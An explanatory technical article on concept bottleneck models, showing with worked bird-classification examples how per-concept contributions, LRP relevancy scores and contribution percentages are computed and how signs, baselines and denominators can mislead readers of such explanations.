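# How Much Each Concept Contributes to a Linear Label Prediction: Relevancy Scores, Signed Contributions and Their Pitfalls

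## What is a linear label predictor, and what is a concept's contribution to it?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that makes a prediction in two steps. Given a photograph of a bird, it first estimates how far each property on a fixed list applies, such as yellow underparts, a striped wing or a grey bill. It then predicts the species from those estimates alone. The properties are the model's concepts, and people can read and check them. In many of these models, the second step is a weighted sum, and a concept's contribution is its term in that sum. Researchers display contributions as bar charts or percentages to explain a model's predictions.

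Researchers built models of this kind for recognising faces and animals in 2009, but neural networks that predicted labels directly from pixels soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the approach and named it. Its motivating example was a radiologist who wants to know whether a model would still predict severe arthritis if it had found no bone spur in the x-ray. The paper also gave a simple way to convert an ordinary neural network into such a model, by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept.

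The part of the model up to that layer, the concept encoder, turns an image into one number per concept, called the concept activation. The part after it, the label predictor, turns the activations into a score for each label. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) calls these parts the concept extractor and the inference layer, and describes the inference layer as typically linear and sparse (most of its weights are zero).

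A label predictor can also be nonlinear. Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer to identify birds, but mostly used a small three-layer network to grade arthritis in knee x-rays. The network's output, unlike the linear layer's, does not split into one term per concept. Their bird data, the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), consist of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. They used 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts, and much of the later work on these models uses the same photographs.

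### The sum and a worked example

For each label k, a linear label predictor computes

z_k = Σ_j w_kj c_j + b_k

Here c_j is the activation of concept j, and w_kj is the weight that connects concept j to label k. A higher activation raises the label's score if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The bias b_k is a constant added to the label's score for every image. The total, z_k, is the class logit, a raw score that can be any real number. Softmax then converts the logits of all the labels into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The label with the largest logit gets the largest probability.

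An invented model has four concepts and two labels, Oriole and Tanager. For one photograph, its concept encoder produces the activations below. Each concept's contribution to a label is its weight for that label times its activation.

| Concept | Activation | Oriole weight | Oriole contribution | Tanager weight | Tanager contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow underparts | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
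| Striped wing | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Grey bill | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Blue crown | 0.1 | −3 | −0.3 | −3 | −0.3 |
| Bias | | | 0.4 | | 0.4 |
| **Class logit** | | | **3.0** | | **2.25** |

The model predicts Oriole, and softmax puts its probability at about 68 per cent against 32 for the Tanager.

The Oriole's terms add up exactly to its logit: 1.8 + 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 3.0. Each concept's term is the amount by which the logit would change if that concept's activation were zero. If the activation for yellow underparts were 0 instead of 0.9, the Oriole's logit would drop by 1.8, from 3.0 to 1.2. The drop would be the same whatever the wing or the bill looked like.

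Zhang, Barry and Brandao point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) that logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, can miss interactions between concepts. Because each concept contributes independently in the bird model above, a striped wing cannot count for more when the underparts are yellow.

The same arithmetic works for models of any size. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters and more than 33,000 named concepts. The logit of each possible output token (a word or piece of a word) is exactly the sum of contributions from the named concepts, contributions from a larger set of unnamed concepts, and a remainder. A decomposition can therefore be exact even when part of it has no readable meaning. In the bird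 example, the only such part is the bias.

### Weight and contribution

A concept's weight is the same for every picture once training ends, but its contribution is specific to one prediction, so the two can rank concepts very differently. Blue crown has the largest weight in magnitude in the Oriole's row of the model, −3, but it lowers the logit by only 0.3 in this prediction because the encoder detected almost no blue crown. With an activation of 0.9, its contribution would have been −2.7 and the Oriole's logit would have been 0.6.

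*A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) uses the same linear formula, with concepts that are either 0 or 1, but defines a concept's importance for a class as the absolute value of its weight instead of its contribution. By that measure, blue crown is the Oriole's most important concept in every photograph, even those with no blue in them. The measure shows how much a concept could matter to a class, but not whether it mattered in a given case.

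Weights also depend on units. Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, gives a formula that predicts a car's horsepower as 2.466 times its top speed in miles per hour, minus 13.13 times its length in metres, plus 0.063 times its engine displacement in cubic centimetres, minus 206.9. Length has by far the largest coefficient in magnitude. But for a car 4.5 metres long with a 2,000 cc engine, length subtracts about 59 horsepower while displacement adds 126. Measuring length in centimetres would shrink its coefficient to about 0.13 without changing any prediction.

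Weights and contributions are both useful, and some researchers show both. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for building concept bottleneck models without hand-labelled concepts. It uses a flow diagram of the weights to show how the model treats a whole class. In one diagram, "citrus fruit" connects to both Orange and Lemon, and the colour concepts distinguish them. For a single picture, the paper shows the contributions as bars, and the longest bar for one correctly identified Red-headed Woodpecker is "a red head".

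The difference matters even for counting how many concepts a model uses. An earlier measure counted the non-zero weights per class. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) instead count how many concepts are needed to cover a set fraction, such as 95 per cent, of the absolute contributions to a class score for one image. They do this because a class like "pineapple" includes both peeled fruit and plants in a field, so it may need many non-zero weights even though any one image uses only a few of them.

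### What the activations are, and how the model learns them

The activations in the example lie between 0 and 1 and can be read as probabilities, which many models use. Other models use the concept's own logit, the raw score that the sigmoid function converts into a probability. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, a probability of 0.9 to about 2.2, and a probability of 0.1 to about −2.2, so a concept that is probably absent has a negative activation. A third option is to standardise the activation by subtracting its average over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation. A negative value then means that the activation is below its average for the training images.

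Some researchers instead round each concept's probability to 0 or 1. *CB-SLICE* (2026) trains its linear layer on these rounded values, with probabilities of at least 0.5 becoming 1, to reduce leakage (information that an activation carries beyond the concept it is named after).

These choices often have little to do with how people will read the contributions. *VLG-CBM* (2024) normalises its concept logits by the training mean and variance before the final layer. De Santis and colleagues do much the same because, they say, the software that fits their sparse layer assumes standardised inputs. Koh and colleagues fed logits to the label predictor in two of their three training schemes. When they switched one of those models to probabilities, its error on the bird dataset rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent, and they suspected that the sigmoid makes optimisation harder. But logits make it harder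 to correct a concept by hand, because no logit value means "definitely present". They used the 95th percentile of the training values for "present" and the 5th for "absent", a choice they call arbitrary.

The three training schemes differ in what the label predictor learns from.

In *independent* training, the encoder learns to predict the concept annotations, and the label predictor separately learns to predict labels from the true annotations. The label predictor receives the encoder's estimates only when the model is used. Zhang and colleagues note that it is therefore trained on clean data but then applied to noisy data.

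*Sequential* training removes the mismatch. The encoder learns first and is then frozen, and the label predictor learns from the encoder's actual outputs.

In *joint* training, both parts learn at once by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. A smaller λ gives the concepts less weight, and as λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with no concepts. For birds, Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01. Joint training tends to give the best accuracy, but it lets the encoder adjust the activations to suit the labels, so they can stop matching their intended meanings.

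In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) repeated all of these schemes on the same bird data with a different encoder. The table gives the share of test photographs that each model assigned to the right species. The second column follows the design of Koh and colleagues.

| Training | Label predictor learns from | Koh and colleagues | Furby and colleagues |
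|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True annotations, 0 or 1 | 76.0% | 77.5% |
| Sequential | Concept logits | 75.7% | 75.4% |
| Joint | Concept logits | 80.1% | 78.8% |
| Joint, with sigmoid | Concept probabilities | 77.6% | 75.4% |

The four models differ little in accuracy but far more in their explanations. For one correctly classified Baltimore Oriole, Furby and colleagues found that the independent model and the joint model with a sigmoid gave positive scores only to concepts they had predicted as present. The other two gave positive scores to concepts they had predicted as absent and negative scores to concepts they had predicted as present.

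### What the exact sum leaves open

The most obvious problem is the sign of the contribution. In the worked example, the bird almost certainly has no blue crown, and the weight of −3 implies that an oriole should not have one. The contribution is still −0.3, even though the absence fits the label. If the same estimate is expressed as a logit and the weight is unchanged, the contribution becomes −2.2 × −3, or about +6.6. (A model trained on logits would learn different weights, but the sign can still reverse.) *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), which applies concept scores to text, notes that where activations can be negative, a negative activation and a negative weight together count as positive evidence. Chart labels do not always make the signs clear. Oikarinen and colleagues and De Santis and colleagues both write "NOT" before some concept names, which marks a negative weight in their class-level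 diagrams but a negative activation in their charts for single images.

A concept that contributes positively to a label's logit does not always raise that label's probability, because the probability depends on the logits of all the labels. Yellow underparts makes the largest contribution to the Oriole's logit. Setting its activation to zero lowers the Oriole's logit to 1.2, but it lowers the Tanager's by more, to 0, so the Oriole's probability rises from 68 to 77 per cent.

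A concept's contribution also depends on the baseline it is measured from. Weight times activation measures from zero, and what zero means depends on the scale. Rousseeuw measures each term from the variable's average. If grey bill had an average activation of 0.7 over the training images, its contribution to the Oriole by that method would be 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.05, instead of the +0.3 in the table. The logit would stay at 3.0 because the difference moves into the constant. For standardised activations, zero is already the average. Oikarinen and colleagues corrected one mistaken "poke bonnet" (a type of hat) prediction to "strainer" by changing the activation of "a hat" from 2.70 to 0. On a standardised scale, that 0 means the average activation of "a hat" over the training images, not the absence of a hat.

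Finally, the sum does not show how the encoder produced the activations, so the 0.9 for yellow underparts may not have come from yellow underparts in the image. De Santis and colleagues note that the final layer is interpretable, but the concept prediction that feeds it remains a black box. The bird data illustrate the problem. Koh and colleagues replaced the noisy original annotations with a majority vote for each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them. Furby and colleagues, who used the same version, point out that male and female mallards therefore have identical concept labels despite looking quite different. An encoder trained on such labels can match the label for a mallard's head colour by recognising the species, even when the bird in the picture has a head of another colour.

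## How are relevancy scores and contribution percentages calculated?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a neural network's output score among its inputs. It starts at the output and works backwards one layer at a time, splitting each unit's score among the units that feed it. The amount that reaches a unit is its relevancy score. Under LRP's conservation principle, the total of these scores should stay the same from layer to layer. Fraunhofer HHI, the German institute that developed LRP with TU Berlin and the University of Oslo, dates the method to 2015 in its overview, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*.

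The method was designed for deep networks, where we can't read the shares directly. For a single linear layer, its basic rule gives exactly the contributions in the worked example.

### The basic rule for one linear layer

The basic rule, LRP-0, divides the relevance of each output among the layer's inputs in proportion to their terms in the output's sum. For a label predictor, it is

R_j = Σ_k [ w_kj c_j / (Σ_i w_ki c_i + b_k) ] × R_k

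R_k is the relevance of label k, and R_j is the relevance that concept j receives. To explain one label, set its relevance to its logit, z_k, and set the relevance of every other label to zero. Only one term of the outer sum remains. Its denominator is the weighted sum plus the bias, which is also z_k, so the two cancel:

R_j = (w_kj c_j / z_k) × z_k = w_kj c_j

In the bird example, yellow underparts contribute 1.8 of the Oriole's logit of 3.0, or 60 per cent. LRP-0 therefore gives them a relevance of 60 per cent of 3.0, which is also 1.8.

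The bias acts as an extra input whose activation is always 1, so it receives 0.4. The four concepts together receive 2.6, so the scores add up to the total of 3.0 only if the bias is included. An implementation can also leave the bias out of the denominator, which divides its share among the concepts and makes their scores alone add up to 3.0. Yellow underparts then receive 1.8 / 2.6 × 3.0 = 2.08. The extra 0.28 is credit for a constant that the model adds to the Oriole's logit for every image.

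Propagation can also start from 1 instead of from the logit. The scores are then fractions of the logit: 0.60 for yellow underparts, 0.27 for the striped wing, 0.10 for the grey bill, −0.10 for the blue crown and 0.13 for the bias.

LRP-0 divides by the logit, so it becomes unstable when the logit is near zero. LRP's epsilon rule reduces this instability by making the denominator slightly larger in magnitude, but some relevance is lost. With an epsilon of 0.1, yellow underparts would receive 1.74 instead of 1.8. LRP's alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative terms separately, and in one common setting it passes relevance only to the positive terms.

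*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) contrasts this kind of decomposition with sensitivity analysis, which scores each input of a linear model by its squared or absolute weight and ignores the activation. The paper argues that a feature should intuitively count as relevant if it is present and the classifier reacts to it.

### Percentages for a Baltimore Oriole

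Furby and colleagues applied LRP-0 to the label predictors of their four bird models. Each predictor is a single linear layer connecting 112 concepts to 200 species, so it has 22,400 weights. They used a mixture of rules for the encoder, a 16-layer image network called VGG-16. This mixture is similar to the one in Montavon, Binder and colleagues' overview chapter, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019).

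Furby and colleagues took their percentage method from *VADR*, in which Taylor, Hiley and colleagues (2020) compared how much video and audio each contributed to the decisions of networks that recognise activities. Furby and colleagues replaced video and audio with concepts and calculated each concept's share of the total relevance. They reasoned that this is possible because LRP conserves that total. Since each concept is a single number, they did not have to correct for some concepts having more inputs than others.

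Their appendix lists the results for one photograph of a Baltimore Oriole. These are some of the rows for the independent model, whose label predictor learned from the true annotations:

| Concept | Activation | Relevancy | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow underparts | 1.0 | 0.0728 | 6.933% |
| Striped wing | 1.0 | 0.0696 | 6.623% |
| Multi-coloured tail | 1.0 | 0.0658 | 6.270% |
| Grey bill | 1.0 | 0.0628 | 5.977% |
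| Duck-like shape | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.837% |
| Brown forehead | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.770% |
| Black eye | 1.0 | 0.0079 | 0.751% |
| Blue crown | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.281% |
| White upperparts | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0% |

No concept dominates. The largest share is under 7 per cent, and 38 concepts have shares above zero.

But 14 of those 38 concepts have an activation and a relevancy of 0, and together they are assigned about 4.8 per cent of the contribution. A duck-like shape, which the model did not detect, ranks above a black eye, which it did. The relevancy scores of the other 24 concepts sum to 1.000, so dividing by their total would give yellow underparts 7.28 per cent. The reported 6.933 per cent implies a divisor of about 1.05. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because a share of 0.837 per cent would need a relevancy of about 0.0088, which would be visible in the table's four decimal places.

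The main text and the appendix give different figures for the same photograph and model. In the main text, the top three concepts are white upperparts (6.04 per cent), yellow primary colour (5.83 per cent) and a multi-coloured tail (5.39 per cent). In the appendix, white upperparts and yellow primary colour both have an activation of 0 and a share of 0.0 per cent. Furby and colleagues trained each model three times and used the best one, so the two sets of figures may come from different runs, but the paper does not explain the difference.

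It does not explain the 14 unexpected shares either, but the appendix contains a strong clue. Relevancy is proportional to weight times activation, so dividing a concept's relevancy by its activation recovers its weight, up to a constant factor. In the independent model, the activations are all close to 0 or 1, so a share based on weights looks much like a share based on relevancy. The joint model without a sigmoid makes it possible to tell them apart, because its activations are logits of many different sizes. In these rows for the same photograph, the logits are calculated from the probabilities in the appendix:

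| Concept | Probability | Logit | Relevancy | Relevancy ÷ logit | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | 0.9978 | 6.12 | −0.2795 | −0.0457 | 5.794% |
| Grey bill | 0.9851 | 4.19 | −0.1078 | −0.0257 | 3.269% |
| Black upper tail | 0.0649 | −2.67 | 0.0530 | −0.0199 | 2.525% |
| All-purpose bill | 0.0947 | −2.26 | 0.0373 | −0.0165 | 2.098% |

Ignoring signs, the yellow belly has more than five times the relevancy of the black upper tail, but its share is only 2.3 times as large, the same as the ratio of their weights. The other two rows fit the same pattern.

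The reported percentages therefore appear to be shares of the weights, not of the relevancy scores. That would explain how a concept with no activation can have a share, because it still has a weight. It would also make the percentages a form of sensitivity analysis, measuring how strongly the label predictor responds to a concept rather than how much the concept added to this bird's score. In the independent model, 74 concepts have a share of exactly 0.0 per cent, although ordinary training rarely produces weights of exactly zero. The calculation may have set negative weights to zero first.

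The mistake would be small for the independent model, because the 24 detected concepts keep their order and lose only about 5 per cent of their shares, but it would change the ranking for the models that use logits.

### A share for what the concepts do not explain

In a concept bottleneck model, the named concepts and the bias account for the whole logit. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) calculates contributions for ordinary image classifiers. These have no concept layer, so the calculation also needs a term for the part of the logit that the concepts don't account for.

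The last layer of such a classifier computes the logit as w_k · a + b_k. Here a is a list of unnamed activations, w_k is the label's list of weights, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Zhou and colleagues first train detectors for 660 objects and parts of objects, such as hedges and sofas, on images in which people have marked where each one appears. Each detector is also a list of weights over the same activations, and they rescale it to a standard length. They then rebuild the label's weights from the detectors:

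w_k = s_1 q_1 + s_2 q_2 + … + s_n q_n + r

Each q is a concept's detector, each s is a coefficient, and r is the residual, the part of the weights that the chosen concepts cannot reproduce. The method adds one concept at a time, each time choosing the one that leaves the smallest residual while keeping every coefficient positive. Taking the dot product of both sides with the activations a splits the logit into a contribution of s_j (q_j · a) from each concept j and r · a from the residual.

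For one picture that the network labelled "topiary garden", the shares were:

| Component | Share |
|---|---|
| Hedge | 20.99% |
| Palm | 7.57% |
| Tail | 6.60% |
| Brush | 5.72% |
| Sculpture | 5.17% |
| Sheep | 4.53% |
| Flower | 3.44% |
| Residual | 45.97% |

These add up to 99.99 per cent, so the bias has no share. The residual is more than twice as large as the hedge's share. If the residual were left out, the hedge's share would rise to 39 per cent, and the explanation would look much more complete than it is. Such a large residual is not unusual. For a scene classifier built on ResNet-50, the mean residual was 65.9 per cent, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that most of the network's behaviour lies outside their concepts.

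The method requires positive coefficients on the grounds that negated concepts are harder to understand. A label's description can therefore include "hedge" but never "not hedge". A concept's contribution for a particular image can still be negative, because it is the coefficient times the detector's response to that image, and the response can be below zero. For example, a coefficient of 0.5 and a response of −0.8 give a contribution of −0.4.

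### Standardised contributions and learned relevance

Oikarinen and colleagues multiply the weight by the standardised activation:

contribution of concept j to label k = w_kj × (c_j − mean_j) / sd_j

An activation of 0.6 for a concept with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2 is normalized to −0.5, and multiplying that by a weight of 0.5 gives a contribution of −0.25. The chart ranks concepts by the absolute value of their contributions, so it includes strong evidence of either sign. For the Red-headed Woodpecker, the absence of "a rosy breast" increased the model's confidence because a negative activation was multiplied by a negative weight, giving a positive contribution.

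*MACE* (Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues, 2020) attaches an explanation module to a trained image classifier. The module learns ten concepts for each class without any labels, and represents each concept in an image as a list of 32 numbers instead of a single activation. A concept's relevance is the weighted sum of its 32 numbers. The module adds up the relevances of a class's concepts and applies a sigmoid to estimate the classifier's probability for that class, so positive relevance raises the estimate and negative relevance lowers it. For a picture of a wolf, the classifier ranked "fox" second, and only one fox concept, the legs, had positive relevance.

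The relevances sum exactly to the module's estimate. Kumar and colleagues train the module to match the classifier's probabilities, so the scores describe the classifier only as well as the module approximates it. LRP-0 on a linear label predictor doesn't need this approximation, because it splits the logit that the model itself computed.

### What to divide by

To turn contributions into percentages, someone must choose a total. This table shows four choices for the Oriole:

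| Concept | Contribution | Signed sum (2.6) | Logit with bias (3.0) | Sum of absolute values (3.2) | Positive terms only (2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow underparts | 1.8 | 69% | 60% | 56% | 62% |
| Striped wing | 0.8 | 31% | 27% | 25% | 28% |
| Grey bill | 0.3 | 12% | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Blue crown | −0.3 | −12% | −10% | 9% | none |
| Bias | 0.4 | none | 13% | none | none |

Every column is correct, but the same contribution of 1.8 ranges from 56 to 69 per cent depending on the formula. Dividing by the sum of absolute values gives the grey bill and the blue crown the same share, so the chart must also show the sign to make clear that the grey bill raises the score and the blue crown lowers it. Counting only positive terms leaves out the blue crown.

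Dividing by the signed sum keeps the sign of each share and makes the shares add up to 100 per cent, but the shares can become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose the encoder raises the activation of blue crown from 0.1 to 0.8. Its contribution falls to −2.4, and the signed sum falls to 0.5. The shares become 360 per cent for yellow underparts, 160 for the striped wing, 60 for the grey bill and −480 for the blue crown, although the first three concepts contribute exactly what they did before. The predicted probabilities also stay the same, at 68 per cent for the Oriole and 32 for the Tanager, because blue crown has the same weight for both labels. Dividing by the sum of absolute values would instead give shares of 34, 15, 6 and 45 per cent.

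If the activation rises to 1, the signed sum becomes −0.1 and the sign of every share reverses. Yellow underparts still add 1.8 to the logit, but their share is now −1,800 per cent, while the blue crown, which subtracts 3, has a share of +3,000 per cent. Including the bias raises the total to +0.3 and restores the signs, but the shares are still huge. The model predicts an Oriole throughout. Relevancy scores that start from 1 are also shares of a signed total, so a negative total is one possible cause of the reversed signs in two of Furby and colleagues' other models.

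Contributions also cancel in real models. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) use an algorithm to find concepts inside a trained network, then name them by looking at example images. They list the largest contributions for a photograph of an electric ray that their model mistook for a stingray. The stingray's logit was 1.97.

| Concept | Weight for stingray | Contribution | Share of logit | Share of the five absolute values |
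|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or green dots | 0.30 | 1.77 | 90% | 36% |
| Blue dotted ray skin | 0.68 | 1.67 | 85% | 34% |
| Dotted ray skin | −0.72 | −0.93 | −47% | 19% |
| Green | −0.21 | −0.36 | −18% | 7% |
| Unnamed concept | −0.17 | −0.20 | −10% | 4% |

Two concepts together contribute about 175 per cent of the logit. A chart could show the same contribution of 1.77 from the blue or green dots as either "90 per cent of the decision" or "36 per cent of the decision".

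When only the top few concepts are shown, their contributions add up to a different total from the logit. For the correct label, electric ray, the five largest contributions add up to 2.15, but the logit was 1.65, so the terms left off the list subtract about 0.5. Negative logits are common for labels that the model rejects. For the same photograph, the goldfish logit was −2.81, so a concept that added 0.5 to it would have a share of −18 per cent.

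The sum of absolute values is the safest denominator for percentages, provided that the chart shows each contribution's sign separately. It is zero only when every contribution is zero, and no share can exceed 100 per cent. But this sum differs between photographs, so comparing a concept's effect across photographs requires the contributions themselves.

### Scores for a whole class

A score for a whole class needs to combine many images, except for the simplest option, the absolute weight |w_kj|, which uses none. Zhou and colleagues do something similar with their coefficients, which they draw as lines of different thickness between labels and concepts.

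A concept can have a high relevancy score but contribute nothing to a typical prediction, as *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* shows. Its five most important concepts for Bewick's Wren have scores between 0.0840 and 0.1069. A language model interpreted the third and fourth as open grassland and snatching food. Both have an activation of 0 in correctly classified photographs of the bird, so they add nothing to the logit. They affect it when they are wrongly activated, as they were in one photograph that the model misclassified.

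The alternative is to calculate the contribution for every image, drop the signs and take the average:

mean absolute contribution = average of |w_kj c_j| = |w_kj| × average of |c_j|

A concept now scores highly only if its weight and average activation are both large. If yellow underparts had an average activation of 0.9 in Oriole photographs and blue crown had one of 0.05, their scores would be 1.8 and 0.15, even though blue crown has the larger weight.

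The result depends on which images are averaged. Blue crown might have an average activation of 0.2 across photographs of all species, which would raise its score for the Oriole to 0.6. An average over Orioles shows which concepts usually raise the Oriole logit, while an average over all birds also reflects which concepts keep other species from being labelled Orioles.

Standardising the activations brings the two kinds of class score closer, because it gives every concept the same standard deviation over the training images. The scores still differ for rare concepts. The average absolute standardised activation of a yes-or-no concept is 1 if the concept is present in half of the images, but about 0.2 if it is present in 1 per cent of them.

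Kumar and colleagues average the signed relevance of each concept over the images of its class, so positive and negative values can cancel. A concept that adds 2 to the score in half the images and subtracts 2 in the other half has an average of 0 by this method, but a mean absolute contribution of 2.

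## When does a negative contribution mislead?

A contribution is negative whenever the weight and the activation have opposite signs. This can happen when a concept that counts against the label is present, or when one that supports the label is missing. The table below shows both cases, using the Oriole's weights from the worked example, 2 for yellow underparts and −3 for blue crown. In each row, the encoder gives the concept a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. The contribution depends on whether the label predictor receives that probability or the matching logit (2.2 or −2.2).

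| Weight | Activation | With logits | With probabilities | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Yellow underparts, 0.9 | +4.4 | +1.8 | A feature of the label is present |
| Positive | Yellow underparts, 0.1 | −4.4 | +0.2 | A feature of the label is missing |
| Negative | Blue crown, 0.9 | −6.6 | −2.7 | A feature that counts against the label is present |
| Negative | Blue crown, 0.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | A feature that counts against the label is missing |

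The last row is a double negative, so with logits the missing crown raises the Oriole's score. Standardised activations follow the same pattern, except that "present" means above the training average and "missing" means below it.

If the activations are probabilities, the double negative disappears because a probability cannot be negative. The contribution then always has the same sign as the weight, whether or not the concept is present. An absent concept also has a contribution close to zero, even if its weight is large. For example, a weight of −30 and an activation of 0.01 give a contribution of only −0.3.

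The model still uses the concept's absence, but the effect is included in the bias. When every activation is zero, the logit equals the bias, so the bias already includes whatever the absence of all the concepts adds to the logit. We can move some of this effect to the crown by replacing "blue crown" with "no blue crown", which has an activation of 0.9 and a weight of +3, and lowering the bias from 0.4 to −2.6 to compensate. The Oriole's logit is still 1.8 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 2.7 − 2.6 = 3.0, and every other photograph's logit is unchanged too. But the crown now contributes +2.7 instead of −0.3, which makes it the largest contribution in the chart.

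In Furby and colleagues' two models that use probabilities, only present concepts had relevancy, because an activation of 0 gives a relevancy of 0 for any weight. They consider this closer to human decision-making, but it would have happened whatever weights the models had learned.

### An oriole with its signs reversed

The sequential model and the joint model without a sigmoid use logits, and their relevancy scores for the same correctly identified Baltimore Oriole look backwards. These are some of the rows for the sequential model:

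| Concept | Probability | Relevancy | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow underparts | 1.0 | −0.1877 | 5.833% |
| Striped wing | 1.0 | −0.1963 | 5.464% |
| Black under-tail | 1.0 | −0.2436 | 4.412% |
| Yellow back | 0.0 | 0.1915 | 3.079% |
| Blue crown | 0.0 | 0.1872 | 2.879% |
| Brown forehead | 0.0 | 0.1943 | 2.249% |

If we take the scores at face value, yellow underparts counted against the Oriole almost exactly as much as the missing blue crown counted for it. Among the concepts in the table with non-zero relevancy, all 20 present concepts have negative relevancy and all 35 absent concepts have positive relevancy.

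The percentages don't show this, because they are positive for every concept with a score. A user who saw only "yellow underparts, 5.833 per cent" would assume that the yellow underparts helped. The two columns also rank the concepts differently. Yellow underparts rank first by share but fifth by magnitude of relevancy, while the brown forehead ranks 17th by share and third by relevancy. The shares appear to follow the weights instead of the relevancy scores, as explained in the previous section.

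The shares can be just as confusing when the model is wrong. The sequential model misclassified a Herring Gull as a Red-legged Kittiwake, and the concept with the largest share, at 6.035 per cent, was an all-purpose bill, which the model had given a probability of only 19 per cent.

Furby and colleagues suggest that the two models learned to prioritise the absence of concepts over their presence. They note that the signs are not reversed for every test photograph, and they leave the cause open. At least two features of the arithmetic could explain the reversed signs, but Furby and colleagues do not test either.

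One possible explanation is that the inputs can be negative. This explains why absent concepts have scores at all, since a probability near 0 becomes a large negative logit. It could also explain their positive signs, if their weights are negative. But the present concepts have positive logits, so they would need negative weights too. The model would have to identify orioles even though yellow underparts, a striped wing and a black under-tail all lower the Oriole's score. Individual weights can have unexpected signs when concepts are correlated, but it would be surprising if all 55 scored concepts had negative weights.

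The other possibility is the sign reversal described in the previous section, which happens when contributions are divided by a negative total. The sequential model's relevancy scores add up to about 1, with about −2 from the present concepts and +3 from the absent ones. If the present concepts had originally contributed +2 and the absent ones −3, dividing by their total of −1 would produce this pattern. In that case, the yellow underparts did raise the Oriole's score.

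Several details favour this second explanation:

- The 57 concepts with no share appear in the sequential model's table as "−0.0%", but the corresponding entries for the independent model are "0.0%". Computers can keep a sign on zero, and dividing zero by a negative number gives −0.0. The divisor behind the percentages was therefore probably negative. This would also happen if the total were positive and all the remaining weights were negative, so it is only a hint.
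- The independent and sequential models share an encoder, and their label predictors seem to rely on similar concepts. Yellow underparts, a striped wing, a multi-coloured tail, a grey bill and a yellow belly are among the top six shares in both. In the independent model, these concepts have positive relevancy. It would be odd if the same concepts had strong negative weights in the sequential model.
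- The reversal depends on the photograph. For a Hooded Merganser that the joint model misidentified, present concepts had positive relevancy, and absent concepts had negative relevancy or none. A total can easily be positive for one photograph and negative for another. However, the predicted label was also different, so different weights could be responsible.

A predicted label can have a negative total, because softmax gives the highest probability to the largest logit, even if that logit is negative. The calculation may also have made a negative total more likely by setting negative weights to zero, as the independent model's results suggest. That would have removed every double negative, so the remaining absent concepts could only lower the score. The encoder found only 24 of the 112 concepts in this oriole, so the absent ones could easily outweigh them.

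Some totals also seem to be close to zero. For another correctly identified bird, the joint model's relevancy scores include −5.745 for medium size and +3.684 for a yellow nape. The positive and negative scores each sum to more than 40 in magnitude and almost cancel. The reported share for medium size is an unremarkable 4.032 per cent.

Publishing each weight times its logit, before any division, would show which explanation is right. Negative weights would mean that the models have learned something strange about orioles. If the total is negative instead, the models are behaving sensibly, and dividing by the total has only reversed the signs of the scores.

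### "NOT a rosy breast"

Writing "NOT" before concepts with negative activations, as Oikarinen and colleagues do in their charts for single images, makes double negatives easier to read. The bar still shows the contribution with its usual sign. The four rows of the sign table would become:

- yellow underparts, positive
- NOT yellow underparts, negative
- blue crown, negative
- NOT blue crown, positive

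The woodpecker without a rosy breast is an example of the last kind. The label shows that the lack of a rosy breast raised the score.

But "NOT" implies that the concept is absent, which a below-average activation doesn't show. In the earlier grey-bill example, the bird's activation was 0.6 and the average was 0.7. A chart would label this "NOT grey bill", even though the encoder's output indicates that the bird probably has one. *VLG-CBM* uses the same convention and interprets a negative value to mean that the concept does not appear in the image, which does not follow from the normalisation.

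In the class-level diagrams, "NOT" marks a negative weight instead, so "NOT blue crown" would mean that a blue crown counts against the Oriole in general.

*VLG-CBM* counted how often these negated concepts appeared among the five largest contributions for photographs in the bird dataset. They made up 6,687 of 28,950 entries (23.10 per cent) for the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, and 162 (0.56 per cent) for its own method, which trains the concepts on labels from an object detector.

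The paper treats the lower figure as an advantage, because negated concepts are less informative. One of its examples shows why. For one photograph, the top five concepts from the older method were:

| Concept | Contribution |
|---|---|
| NOT a brown and white color scheme | 1.77 |
| NOT white and black coloration | 1.66 |
| Iridescent feathers | 1.37 |
| NOT a black bib with white stripes | 1.29 |
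| NOT a black and white color scheme | 1.01 |

All the other concepts together contributed 4.22. The four negated concepts therefore account for 5.73 of the 11.32 total, about half. Yet they contain very little information about what the bird looks like, and two of them are almost the same.

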